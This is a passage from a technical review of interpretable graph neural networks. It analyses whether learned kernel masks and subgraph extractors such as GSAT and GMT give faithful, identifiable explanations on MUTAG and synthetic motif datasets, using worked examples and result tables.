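| Dan and colleagues | PROTEINS, REDDIT-BINARY | 4 per dataset | At random | None |
| Noravesh and colleagues | QM9, ZINC | Several | Not stated | None |

Choosing a few masks out of many makes it easier to find one that resembles a known chemical group. If each mask had a 20% chance of resembling one, at least one of 16 would do so 97% of the time. Selecting masks by response or by effect on the loss is safer than selecting them by appearance, but it still leaves out most of what the network learned.

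*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* replaces judgement by eye with the edit-distance score described earlier, in which 1 is a perfect match. On MUTAG, GKNN scores 0.77, KerGNN 0.80 and XGKN 0.81, while ProtGNN, whose prototypes are vectors, scores 0.75. The networks that learn graphs directly therefore have only a small advantage. The score uses the mask nearest to each known motif, so a network with more masks has more chances of a good match. Scoring untrained masks the same way would show how much of the score comes from training.

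### Removing one mask at a time

For MUTAG, Cosmo and colleagues examined how each mask affected classification as well as what it resembled. They trained a network with 16 masks, set the response of one mask to zero, and recalculated the classification loss. They repeated this for every mask and ranked the masks by how much the loss rose. For the top four, they show the mask alongside the training molecule with the strongest response to it, coloured by the response at each atom.

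If removing a mask changes the loss, that is direct evidence that the network relies on the mask, because removing an ignored mask would have no effect. But it does not show that the mask helps to tell the classes apart. Suppose that a network adds the pooled responses of two masks and predicts "mutagenic" if the total is above 150.

| | Mutagenic molecule | Other molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Response of mask A | 100 | 100 |
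| Response of mask B | 60 | 40 |
| Total minus 150 | 10 | −10 |
| With mask A set to zero | −90 | −110 |
| With mask B set to zero | −50 | −50 |

Mask A gives every molecule the same response, so it contains no information about the class. Yet setting it to zero makes the network misclassify every mutagenic molecule with high confidence. If the scores are log-odds and the classes are equally common, the average loss rises by 45 when mask A is set to zero and by 25 for mask B, so ranking the masks by increase in loss puts mask A first.

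Zero is an unrealistic value for mask A, which always responds with 100. Replacing each response with its average over the dataset would avoid this problem. Replacing mask A's response would then have no effect, while replacing mask B's would leave every molecule at exactly 150, where the network does no better than chance. How much this matters for the 16 MUTAG masks depends on how far their typical responses are from zero. With sum pooling over about 18 atoms, the responses to common patterns could be large.

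Duplicate masks can distort the ranking in the opposite direction. If two masks detect the same group, removing one may barely raise the loss because the other still detects it. Dan and colleagues varied the number of masks in SWAG from 2 to 24 on PROTEINS and REDDIT-BINARY and found no significant effect on accuracy. A network with many masks may therefore not need most of them, at least on those datasets.

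In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth randomly changed the masks' node features or edges instead of removing the masks, then checked whether the same input nodes still came out as important. The important nodes changed little in KerGNN, GKNN and ProtGNN. Proszewska and Siddharth suggest that these models may not use their learned patterns as effectively as intended.

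The test compares highlighted nodes rather than predictions, which makes the result less damaging. Changing a mask could reverse a prediction and still leave the same atoms highlighted, for instance if those atoms have the densest neighbourhoods and respond strongly to any mask. But the result still means that a highlighted group of atoms is poor evidence for the particular shape drawn in the mask.

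### Two random starts

If a mask reflects something real in the data, a second training run should produce it again. Cosmo and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting weights on MUTAG, and two more on PTC. They compared each network's four most important masks, ranked by rise in loss, and found them similar. They also show two MUTAG masks, one from each network, that started as different graphs and ended as the same graph.

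An exact match is unlikely to be pure chance. MUTAG's seven atom labels allow more than five million different six-node masks, even counting renumbered copies as one. But most of the atoms are carbon, so two networks could easily agree on a mask made mostly of carbon. Each network also has 16 masks, which gives 256 pairs that could match. Two runs per dataset are too few to estimate how often a given mask recurs.

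*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* reports low consistency for the mask networks and for ProtGNN, especially on real data. Consistency measures whether the nodes highlighted in an input stay the same under variations such as a new random initialisation. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since similar masks may highlight different atoms when the prediction head combines them differently.

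Stable masks also offer little insight if the network that uses them is inaccurate. On PTC, the network of Cosmo and colleagues classified only about 59% of compounds correctly, barely more than the fingerprint baseline, so its masks reveal little about what makes a compound carcinogenic, even though two runs may well agree on them.

### From a useful pattern to a cause

Cosmo and colleagues conclude that their MUTAG masks can "to some extent" be read as patterns that help the network distinguish the classes. The removal experiment gives this claim some support. Feng and colleagues' drawings cannot support their claim about carbon rings, which is about mutagenicity rather than the network.

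When researchers plant a motif and assign labels according to it, a mask that matches the motif shows the cause of the label. This is not guaranteed for MUTAG, whose compounds are all aromatic or heteroaromatic nitro compounds. The presence of a nitro group or an aromatic ring therefore cannot by itself explain why only some of them are mutagenic. Either pattern may still help a network classify the compounds if the number of copies or their surroundings differ between the classes.

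Such a difference could also be a proxy for a property the graph does not show. Debnath and colleagues, who published the MUTAG compounds in 1991, related the compounds' mutagenicity to hydrophobicity (how poorly a compound mixes with water) and to the energies of molecular orbitals. Larger systems of fused carbon rings tend to be more hydrophobic, so a mask that responds to fused rings could predict mutagenicity well even if hydrophobicity were the actual cause. To separate the two, chemists would have to test compounds with different rings but similar hydrophobicity.

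## Different masks that give the same responses

A drawing of a learned mask can mislead even when the network relies on that mask. The prediction head receives only the mask's responses, and two quite different small graphs can give the same response to every input. Swapping one for the other would change neither the predictions nor the classification loss, so the drawing shows just one of many graphs that would have worked equally well.

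### Masks without node attributes

Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis prove that the powers of the product graph's adjacency matrix split into an input part and a mask part, $A_\times^p = A^p \otimes W^p$, where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product. Its entries are all the products of one entry of $A^p$ with one entry of $W^p$. Without attributes, the response is the sum of these entries, which equals the product of two separate sums:

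$$k^{(p)} = \mathbf{1}^\top (A^p \otimes W^p)\,\mathbf{1} = \big(\mathbf{1}^\top A^p\, \mathbf{1}\big)\big(\mathbf{1}^\top W^p\, \mathbf{1}\big).$$

The two factors are the walk counts of the input and the mask, as in the earlier triangle and path example. The mask only sets the scale of the response.

Every node in a hexagon or a pair of separate triangles has two neighbours, so both graphs have $6 \times 2^p$ walks of length $p$ and are interchangeable as masks. The two six-node graphs in which every node has three neighbours are also interchangeable. One is a triangular prism, which has two triangles, and the other links each of three nodes to each of the other three and has no triangles.

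Fractional weights give many more equivalent masks. In a complete graph on six nodes with a weight of 0.4 on every edge, the weights at each node add up to $5 \times 0.4 = 2$, so this mask also has $6 \times 2^p$ weighted walks. Drawing only the edges with weights above 0.5 would show six unconnected nodes, while a cut-off of 0.3 would show the complete graph. Any non-negative weights that add up to 2 at every node have the same effect, and these six conditions on 15 weights leave nine weights free.

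In the 2020 motif experiment, which used no attributes, each six-node mask could affect the responses only through its walk counts for lengths 1, 2 and 3. The count for length 0 is always six, the number of nodes. If all 15 edge weights are positive, there are at least twelve independent ways to change them without changing any response. The two triangles in each mask from the caveman dataset are therefore no evidence that the network detects triangles. It cannot detect them with any masks, because graphs with and without triangles can have the same total walk counts. This is a deduction from the published formulas, not a published finding.

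The masks may have mattered even less than that. In their tests on real datasets, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis apply batch normalisation to the responses, which rescales each one to a standard spread over a batch of graphs. If they also did this in the motif experiment, normalisation cancelled out the mask's factor, and the masks received practically no gradient from the loss.

Comparing masks with neighbourhoods instead of whole graphs gives the network more information about the input, but it does not make the masks any more distinct. With a random-walk kernel on unlabelled graphs, the response at a node is the neighbourhood's walk count times the mask's walk count, so for a single walk length the response maps of all masks differ only by a constant factor. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* measures redundancy as the rank correlation between two masks' pooled responses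 across a dataset, and reports significant redundancy in the models it tests. In the single-length case above, this correlation would be exactly 1 for any two masks.

The diversity penalty of Lee and colleagues does not help in this case. It lowers the average kernel value between masks. Without attributes, the kernel value of two masks is the product of their walk counts, so training can lower the average by thinning out the masks, even if their shapes stay the same.

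### Masks with attributes

With attributes $X$ for the input and $Z$ for the mask, the response can be rearranged as

$$k^{(p)} = \sum_{a,b} \big[X^\top A^p X\big]_{ab}\, \big[Z^\top W^p Z\big]_{ab}.$$

The mask acts only through the matrices $Z^\top W^p Z$, which have one row and one column per attribute. If the attributes are atom types, entry $(a,b)$ is the number of walks of length $p$ that start at an atom of type $a$ and end at one of type $b$. Lee and colleagues published this identity in 2024 as a criticism of how the network uses its parameters. A large mask has few effective parameters if the data have few attributes. The identity also limits what can be inferred from a drawing of the mask, because different masks can produce the same matrices and therefore the same responses.

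Atom types remove much of the ambiguity, but not for carbon rings, which matter most for MUTAG. A ring of six carbons and two separate rings of three carbons both have $6 \times 2^p$ walks of length $p$, all from carbon to carbon. A random-walk mask that looks like a benzene ring could therefore be replaced by two three-membered rings, which are rare in molecules, without changing its responses.

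Attributes do not help when every input node has the same vector $x$. The first matrix is then $(\mathbf{1}^\top A^p \mathbf{1})\, x x^\top$, and the response is again the input's walk count times a number that depends on the mask. A learned layer in front of the masks cannot change this, because it maps equal vectors to equal vectors.

Scores from *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* fit this result. KerGNN's masks match the true motifs less well than GKNN's on BA-2Motifs and BAMultiShapes, two synthetic datasets used without node features. On BAMultiShapes, KerGNN scores 0.72 and GKNN scores 0.83. KerGNN does slightly better than GKNN on MUTAG, which has atom types. The two networks also train their masks differently, so the kernel may not be the only cause.

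Real-valued attributes create another ambiguity. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Replacing $W$ by $QWQ^\top$ and $Z$ by $QZ$ leaves $Z^\top W^p Z$ unchanged for every $p$. The matrix $QWQ^\top$ is a valid mask as long as it has no self-loops or negative weights.

In a triangular mask with equal edge weights and one node each for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, applying $Q = \tfrac{2}{3}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - I$ leaves the edges unchanged but changes the carbon node's attributes from (1, 0, 0) to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Someone labelling that node by its largest attribute would then have to choose between nitrogen and oxygen. Yet the original and transformed masks give the same response to every molecule at every walk length.

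Equivalent masks are common. Rotations in six dimensions have 15 parameters, and excluding self-loops from the mask removes five. A connected six-node mask with positive weights on all its edges therefore belongs to a ten-parameter family of equivalent masks.

### Two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel cannot separate

Cosmo and colleagues avoid fractional weights and real-valued attributes, but different masks can also give the same responses in their model. For any graph kernel, the response is an inner product $\phi(\mathcal{M})^\top \phi(G)$, so two masks with the same feature vector $\phi$ give the same response to every input graph. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel uses colour counts as its features, so any two graphs that the 1-WL test fails to separate give the same responses when used as masks.

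One such pair is two triangles joined by an edge and a 2-by-3 grid, which is two squares sharing a side.

1. At round 0, both graphs have six nodes of one colour.
2. At round 1, both have four nodes with two neighbours and two nodes with three.
3. In both graphs, each node with two neighbours is linked to one node of either kind. Each node with three neighbours is linked to two of the first kind and one of the second. The colour classes therefore never split again, and the counts stay at four and two.

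With rounds 0 to 2, the kernel value of either graph with itself is $36 + 20 + 20 = 76$, and so is their value with each other. A mask drawn as two triangles could therefore be replaced by the one drawn as two squares without changing the responses.

The network easily distinguishes the same two graphs when they are inputs. With a triangle mask, a radius of 1, and rounds 0 and 1 of the kernel, every node of the joined triangles scores 18 and every node of the grid scores 12, so the pooled sums are 108 and 72. The network splits an input into neighbourhoods and compares each one with the whole mask, so it can distinguish some graphs as inputs that it can't distinguish as masks.

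Cosmo and colleagues come close to stating this in their argument about expressive power. They note that the response peaks for any mask "fractionally equivalent" to the input, meaning that 1-WL cannot distinguish the mask from the input. They do not return to this point when they interpret the masks.

The problem did not affect their test on this pair of inputs. The test produced a triangle, and no other graph with up to four nodes has the same colour counts. The smallest graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish have six nodes, but Cosmo and colleagues allow masks of up to six, eight or ten nodes in their main experiments.

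The carbon skeleton of naphthalene has ten carbons and eleven bonds, arranged as two six-membered rings that share a bond. Two five-membered rings linked by a bond have the same number of carbons and bonds. The two skeletons also have equal colour counts at every round if bond types are ignored, as they are in these networks. A mask drawn as two fused six-membered rings might therefore be equivalent to one drawn as two linked five-membered rings. The first reading would be more plausible only because fused six-membered rings are known to be common in MUTAG.

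Some features of the drawing are still reliable, because all masks with the same colour counts have the same number of nodes with each label, the same number of edges, and the same combinations of neighbours. But ring sizes and the number of separate pieces can differ, and readers often look for these.

### Why the largest response may not be the best match

A mask that exactly copies the input doesn't always give the highest response. With the random-walk kernel, adding an edge to an unlabelled mask can only increase its walk count, so the denser mask responds at least as strongly to every input. For walks of length 2, a hexagon mask gives a response of $24 \times 24 = 576$ to a hexagon input, while a complete graph on six nodes gives $150 \times 24 = 3{,}600$ to the same input.

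The same bias applies to the input, where nodes with many neighbours dominate the sum. Kriege suggests that this is why random-walk kernels have performed worse than the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, in which a pair of nodes adds at most a fixed amount per round. He tested a family of kernels, using cross-validation to set how much the walk counts mattered. On the social networks, the selected kernels clearly tended to leave the walk counts out.

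The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel gives higher scores to masks made up of the input's most common colours, though it has no general bias towards dense masks. With rounds 0 and 1, the two joined triangles score 56 with themselves but 60 with a hexagon, because after round 1 all six of the hexagon's nodes have the colour that four of the joined triangles' nodes have.

The usual remedy is to normalise the kernel:

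$$\hat{K}(\mathcal{M}, G) = \frac{K(\mathcal{M}, G)}{\sqrt{K(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{M})\,K(G, G)}}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. It never exceeds 1, and an exact copy always reaches 1, so no other mask can score higher than the right one. In the example above, the hexagon's score with the joined triangles becomes 0.94.

After normalisation, other masks can still give the same response as the right one. Masks with equal features still tie, and masks with proportional features now tie as well. For example, an unlabelled ring of six nodes and one of twelve have a normalised Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel value of 1.

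Normalising the unlabelled random-walk kernel with a single walk length removes all the information. Each graph has only one feature, its walk count, so any two graphs with at least one edge score 1. Summing the kernel over walk lengths 0 to 2 before normalising restores a little information. A triangle and a three-node path then score 0.98, compared with 0.53 under the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel and 0 under the kernel that counts three-node graphlets.

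### RWK⁺ and masks that describe the data

Lee and colleagues try to make masks more informative by changing both the kernel and the training goal. Their improved kernel, described earlier, is called RWK⁺ and requires every pair of nodes along a walk to match. They use it in a network called RWK⁺CN, which needs no class labels and trains its masks to maximise the total response to the data:

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} K(G, \mathcal{M}_i).$$

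The masks are meant to describe the most frequent patterns in a set of graphs, whether or not those patterns help with a prediction.

Matching every node removes the ambiguity caused by rotated attributes. In a two-step walk, the similarity at the middle node is now squared, and rotation does not preserve the square. For walks of length 2 and an input of one carbon-nitrogen bond, the original carbon-nitrogen-oxygen triangle and its rotated version both score 4 under the older kernel, but 2 and about 1.7 under RWK⁺.

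Lee and colleagues tested the kernels on 100 two-sided graphs, in which each side had its own colour and every edge joined one side to the other. They trained one mask from 50 random starts and checked whether its colours alternated correctly. With two-step walks alone, the older kernel never succeeded, because two steps always lead back to the same colour and the kernel ignored the middle node. RWK⁺ succeeded every time. The older kernel also reached 100% with three-step walks, so longer walks can sometimes replace the change made in RWK⁺.

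The chains of coloured triangles, used earlier to test the diversity penalty, were harder. The success rates given there are for RWK⁺. The older kernel found neither pattern in any run and often gave all nodes the same colour.

RWK⁺ does not help distinguish shapes whose nodes all have the same label. Every walk of a given length in an all-carbon mask has the same sequence of labels, so a hexagon and two triangles still give equal responses. Any two masks with equal Weisfeiler-Lehman colour counts also give equal responses, because Kriege's results imply that such graphs have the same numbers of labelled walks.

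To distinguish nodes that look alike, Lee and colleagues add "structural colours", extra node features computed by a graph attention network with fixed random weights. They compare these with an ideal case where each node has a unique label. With unique labels, $Z^\top W Z$ is the mask's adjacency matrix (up to the numbering of its nodes), so the responses depend on every edge separately.

In one test, Lee and colleagues used as data 100 copies of an unlabelled graph in which every node has three neighbours. They counted the edits needed to turn the learned mask into that graph.

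| Kernel | Extra node features | Edits from the true graph |
|---|---|---|
| Older random walk | None | 4.38 |
| Older random walk | Unique labels | 4.41 |
| Older random walk | Structural colours | 4.45 |
| RWK⁺ | Unique labels | 3.89 |
| RWK⁺ | Structural colours | 4.10 |

Unique labels did not help the older kernel, even though they make each edge count separately. Finding the right mask therefore requires a training objective that favours it, as well as the ability to tell masks apart.

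It is unclear how much the structural colours contributed. A graph attention network is a form of message passing, so in this graph it gives every node the same vector unless the nodes' inputs differ. There is also no result for RWK⁺ without extra features, so the kernel alone might account for the improvement.

A second test, on labelled six-node rings, does include that case. If labels are ignored, the mask learned with the older kernel was 5.25 edits from the ring, compared with 5.02 for RWK⁺ and 4.82 for RWK⁺ with structural colours. A mask with no edges would be 6 edits away, so even the best result recovered little of the ring.

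The training objective makes the density bias worse because it directly rewards large responses. Lee and colleagues add a penalty on the total edge weight to prevent trivial solutions, so the number of edges in a mask depends partly on the penalty's strength. A bias towards common colours also remained. When they trained a mask on triangles with a one-node tail, the branching node was in the right place, but the mask had an extra node of the most common colour.

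### GOMKCN and one-to-one matching

Wang and colleagues remove the reward for density by changing how the kernel adds up similarities. Their network, GOMKCN, describes each node by a sequence of vectors. The first is the node's own features, the next is the sum of its neighbours' features, and so on for $t$ steps. In matrix form, step $i$ is $A^i F$, where $F$ holds the features. The similarity of two nodes is

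$$s(u,v) = \sum_{i=0}^{t} \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{d\tau}\,\big\|\mathbf{f}_u^{\,i} - \mathbf{f}_v^{\,i}\big\|^2\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\tau$ controls how strict the comparison is. The kernel pairs each input node with at most one mask node and adds up the similarities of the pairs.

No pair can score more than $t+1$, so a graph with $n$ nodes scores at most $n(t+1)$ with any mask. A mask that is an exact copy of the graph always reaches this value. Extra edges change the vectors and lower the score. The calculations below compare several six-node masks with an unlabelled hexagon, using two steps and $\tau = 1$ for the matching kernel. RWK⁺ without its learned normalisation gives the same values as the random-walk kernel here, because there are no labels to match.

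| Mask | Random walk, length 2 | Random walk, lengths 0 to 2, normalised | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 576 | 1 | 18 |
| Two triangles | 576 | 1 | 18 |
| Complete graph, all weights 0.4 | 576 | 1 | 18 |
| Path | 432 | 0.997 | 13.5 |
| Complete graph, all weights 1 | 3,600 | 0.949 | 6.0 |

The matching kernel ranks the dense graph last and clearly separates the path from the hexagon, but two triangles and the complete graph with weights of 0.4 still tie with the hexagon. Without features, a node's vectors contain only the numbers of walks that start from it, which are 1, 2 and 4 for every node in all three masks. Kriege shows that such walk counts never distinguish more nodes than the Weisfeiler-Lehman colours do, so this kernel can't tell the joined triangles from the grid either.

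This contradicts one of Wang and colleagues' conclusions. Their copying test used some target graphs with random features and others with every feature set to 1. The examples they show are accurate in both cases, and they infer that their encoding is different for every such graph. But random graphs are rarely regular, and their unequal walk counts help to determine the edges. Testing a regular graph, such as a hexagon, would have exposed the problem.

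The paper's theorem guarantees a unique encoding only if the matrix of node vectors has full rank, which for six nodes requires at least six columns. With one constant feature and three steps, the matrix has four columns, which is too few. With three random features it has twelve, which is usually enough. The guarantee therefore applies mainly when the nodes already have distinct features.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the network could find patterns without supervision. They built one graph of 1,000 nodes by attaching 40 six-node motifs (ten each of a house, a cup, a wheel and a crown) to a random background. Each node had three random features. They trained eight six-node masks on each node's three-step neighbourhood. As in k-means clustering, the loss counted only the most similar mask for each neighbourhood.

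Four of the eight masks reproduced the four motifs. Three others looked like random pieces of the background, and the last resembled part of a motif that another mask had reproduced. Wang and colleagues attribute the partial copy to how they cut out neighbourhoods, which can include background nodes and leave out some of the motif's nodes.

They also trained a classifier on 8,000 graphs, each containing one of four other motifs, which determined the graph's class. With four masks, it classified every test graph correctly. The masks closely resembled the motifs, and the strongest responses were at the motifs' positions.

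These results are reassuring about density bias, since nothing pushed the masks towards complete graphs, but they are weaker evidence of uniqueness. If all copies of a motif had the same random features, those features almost identified the individual nodes. Wang and colleagues judged the matches by eye and did not run RWK⁺ on either task. They also gave the masks six nodes, the size of the motifs planted in the first test.

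On the real dataset ENZYMES, GOMKCN scored 67.0%, compared with 53.0% for KerGNN and 50.2% for RWK⁺CN in nearly the same architecture. On PROTEINS, also a real dataset, the three were within two points of one another. The paper includes no pictures of masks from these datasets. A perceptron also transforms the node features before they are compared with the masks, so the masks' nodes would have no direct chemical labels.

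The implementation adds one more ambiguity. Finding the best pairing is slow on current machine-learning platforms, so the network goes through the input nodes in order and matches each one to the most similar mask node still available. Suppose input node $a$ has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two mask nodes, and $b$ has 0.9 and 0.1. If $a$ is matched first, the total is 1.0, but if $b$ is matched first, it is 1.7. A mask that exactly copies the input gets the full score in either order, but the response to any other mask can depend on how the atoms are numbered.

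## Models that select or store subgraphs of the input

A structural mask stays the same for every input, so explaining why a network classified a particular molecule as mutagenic requires tracing that prediction back through the masks' responses. A second family of models explains individual predictions more directly. For nitrobenzene, such a model might keep the nitrogen and its two oxygens, predict the class from them, and display them as the reason. Because these models produce an explanation with each prediction, researchers call them self-explainable.

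### An extractor and a classifier

In most of these models, an extractor gives each edge or node of the input a score between 0 and 1. These scores form an input mask, and a classifier predicts the label from the masked graph. Unlike GNNExplainer, these models train the mask and the classifier together, so the classifier learns to work with reduced graphs.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, ran post-hoc explainers on well-trained networks for Mutag, a set of molecules in which the groups NO₂ and NH₂ count as the correct explanation. PGExplainer and a similar method, GraphMask, found good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, but their explanations got much worse as further training lowered the explainers' loss. Someone without a known answer to check against could not have told when to stop training.

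*Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) introduced GISST, an early self-explainable model. GISST learns an importance probability for each edge and node feature during training, and its accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary graph networks.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Soft-mask*, put node masks inside every message-passing layer:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(k)}\, m_v^{(k)} \Big[h_v^{(k-1)} \,\Big\|\, \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} m_u^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big]\Big).$$

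Here $m_v^{(k)}$ is the mask value of node $v$ in layer $k$, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. A node with mask value 0 gets a zero vector and adds nothing to its neighbours' sums, as if it were missing from the graph. This works because the layer has no constant term and sums over neighbours. If it averaged over them, the masked node would still count in the denominator.

A separate small network with a sigmoid output computes the mask values, so they are never exactly 0 or 1. Their absolute size means little, and only differences between nodes in the same layer can be interpreted. If every mask value in a layer dropped from 1 to 0.1, the layer could cancel the change exactly by making its weights 10 times larger for a node's own vector and 100 times larger for its neighbours. Each layer has its own mask, so the network can process separate parts of a graph first and the links between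 them later, but the reader then has several masks to interpret for one prediction.

### Limiting information instead of size

Without some constraint, an extractor could keep the whole graph. A sparsity term, such as a penalty on the sum of the edge scores, can prevent this, but Miao and colleagues object that relevant parts vary too much in size. The groups that make a molecule poorly soluble, for example, range from a single chlorine atom to C₁₀H₉. A penalty that suits one size will cut off part of a larger group or let in irrelevant atoms around a smaller one.

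Their model, GSAT, limits information instead. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ measures how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. For an input $G$, label $Y$ and extracted subgraph $G_S$, the information-bottleneck objective is

$$\max_{G_S}\; I(G_S;Y) - \beta\, I(G_S;G).$$

The first term rewards subgraphs that predict the label, and the second penalises everything else they reveal about the input. Neither term can be computed directly, so GSAT minimises an upper bound on the negative of this objective. The bound consists of the usual classification loss plus $\beta$ times

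$$\sum_{e} \Big[p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\Big],$$

where $p_e$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$ and $r$ is a fixed number, 0.7 by default. The penalty for an edge is 0 when $p_e = 0.7$, 0.36 when the model always keeps the edge, and 1.20 when it always drops it. Edges that do not help the classifier therefore drift towards 0.7, while edges that do help move towards 1. To explain a prediction, GSAT ranks the edges by $p_e$ and displays the top ones.

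The classifier therefore receives far more of the graph than the explanation shows. A BA-2Motifs graph has about 25 edges. If GSAT always keeps the six edges of the house motif and keeps each of the other 19 with probability 0.7, about 13 background edges still reach the classifier in an average sample. The randomness is supposed to make these edges unreliable as evidence rather than remove them.

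### Sampling edges with a usable gradient

A forward pass in training works as follows:

1. A graph network computes a vector for every node.
2. For each edge, a small network takes the vectors of the two endpoints and returns $p_e$.
3. GSAT draws a random weight $\alpha_e$ for each edge and multiplies the adjacency matrix by these weights.
4. The same graph network processes the weighted graph, and a final layer predicts the class.

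A plain random draw of 0 or 1 has no slope with respect to $p_e$, so gradient descent could not train the extractor. GSAT uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which for a yes-or-no choice amounts to drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing

$$\alpha_e = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\log\frac{p_e}{1-p_e} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right).$$

All the randomness is in $u$, so for a given $u$ the weight changes smoothly with $p_e$. The weight exceeds 0.5 exactly when $u > 1 - p_e$, which happens with probability $p_e$. With $p_e = 0.7$ and $u = 0.4$, the weight is 0.61 at temperature $\tau = 1$ and 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$. A low temperature brings the weights closer to 0 and 1 but makes the gradients less stable.

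The quality of the explanations depends on the randomness. When Miao and colleagues used $p_e$ itself as the weight, quality fell more than in any of their other ablations. Removing the information penalty also lowered it, and replacing that penalty with a sparsity penalty gave worse explanations even after tuning.

### When the objective finds the right subgraph

Miao and colleagues prove that the objective selects the right subgraph if that subgraph determines the label and can be recovered from the label. The second condition is restrictive. It fails for mutagenicity if some compounds are mutagenic because of NO₂ and others because of NH₂, since both kinds of compound have the same label.

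Their theorem is also meant to cover labels with random errors, but it can fail there. Suppose two motifs are equally common and the label matches the motif in 90% of graphs. The motif then shares 0.53 bits with the label and 1 bit with the input. With $\beta = 0.9$ it scores $0.53 - 0.9 = -0.37$, while an empty subgraph scores 0, so the objective ranks the empty subgraph above the motif.

GSAT ranked the true edges well. The table gives the explanation AUC with GIN as the underlying network. An AUC of 100 is a perfect ranking, and 50 is chance. Spurious-Motif is a synthetic dataset with three classes, each with its own motif. The background also correlates with the class in the training graphs, more strongly at 0.9 than at 0.5, but not in the test graphs.

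| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | Spurious-Motif, 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 58.9 ± 1.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 69.5 ± 5.6 | 72.3 ± 2.9 |
| GSAT | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 78.5 ± 3.1 | 72.0 ± 4.4 |

On Spurious-Motif at 0.5, GSAT also raised accuracy from 39.9% to 52.7%, which suggests that it relied less on the background. On MolHIV, a molecular dataset without planted motifs, it did about as well as plain GIN.

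Better explanation scores do not always come with better predictions. When training started from a network that had already learned the task, explanation AUC on Spurious-Motif rose by 7 to 12 points, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8. Apparently, an extractor can rank the motif's edges highly while the classifier makes poor use of them.

### Averaging graphs or averaging predictions

The edge probabilities define a distribution over subgraphs, and the corresponding prediction is the average of the classifier's outputs over that distribution. There are usually too many subgraphs to classify them all, so existing models run the classifier once, on a "soft" graph whose edge weights are the probabilities. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) shows that this generally gives a different prediction from the average.

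Two edges are enough to see this. Take a path of three nodes in which each edge has probability 0.5. The classifier is a two-layer linear network that starts every node at 1, sums over neighbours twice, and adds up the results. With edge weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, its output is

$$2w_1^2 + 2w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2.$$

| Edges kept | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 6 |
| Exactly one | 0.50 | 2 |
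| Neither | 0.25 | 0 |

The average output is $0.25 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$. On the soft graph, with both weights at 0.5, the output is $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$. If the network predicts "mutagenic" for outputs above 1.75, it predicts this for three quarters of the sampled graphs, and the average output is also above the threshold, but the soft graph's output is below it.

The difference comes from the squared terms, which count walks that cross an edge and come straight back. In a sampled graph, the edge is either present for both crossings or missing for both, so such a walk exists half the time. The soft graph gives it a weight of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The product $w_1 w_2$ causes no error, because the two edges are independent.

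The gap closes as probabilities approach 0 or 1. In this example it is 1.0 when both probabilities are 0.5, 0.84 at 0.7, and 0.19 at 0.95. This is a problem for GSAT, whose penalty keeps irrelevant edges near 0.7. GSAT draws random weights during training, but they are fractional, and Chen and colleagues count it among the models with this flaw. They also found that its predictions were two to three times less sensitive to random changes in the edge scores than predictions averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs.

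They propose two remedies:

- **GMT-lin** applies the edge scores in only one round of message passing and uses the plain adjacency matrix in the others. No score is then multiplied by itself, so for a linear network the two answers agree. But the other rounds run over all the input's edges, which lets the rest of the graph influence the prediction.
- **GMT-sam** samples several subgraphs with edges that are fully present or absent, classifies each one, and averages the outputs. After training, it freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on the extracted subgraphs, so that prediction no longer needs many samples.

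The results below are for Spurious-Motif with GIN, at correlation strengths 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Model | Explanation AUC | Accuracy, original classifier (%) | Accuracy, retrained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 74.5, 73.0, 65.3 | 47.5, 43.6, 45.4 | 46.5, 45.1, 47.8 |
| GMT-lin | 76.1, 76.5, 80.6 | 47.7, 53.1, 46.2 | – |
| GMT-sam | 85.5, 84.7, 73.5 | 46.9, 48.8, 46.8 | 60.1, 54.3, 55.8 |

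GMT-sam improves the explanation AUC by 8 to 12 points. Most of its accuracy gain appears only after retraining, and retraining GSAT's classifier helps little, so both the better extractor and the new classifier are needed. The averaging flaw may not explain the whole difference. GMT-lin removes much of the same flaw, yet it barely improves on GSAT at 0.5 and gives better explanations than GMT-sam at 0.9. GMT-sam also changes how gradients pass through the sampling step, which could account for part of its advantage.

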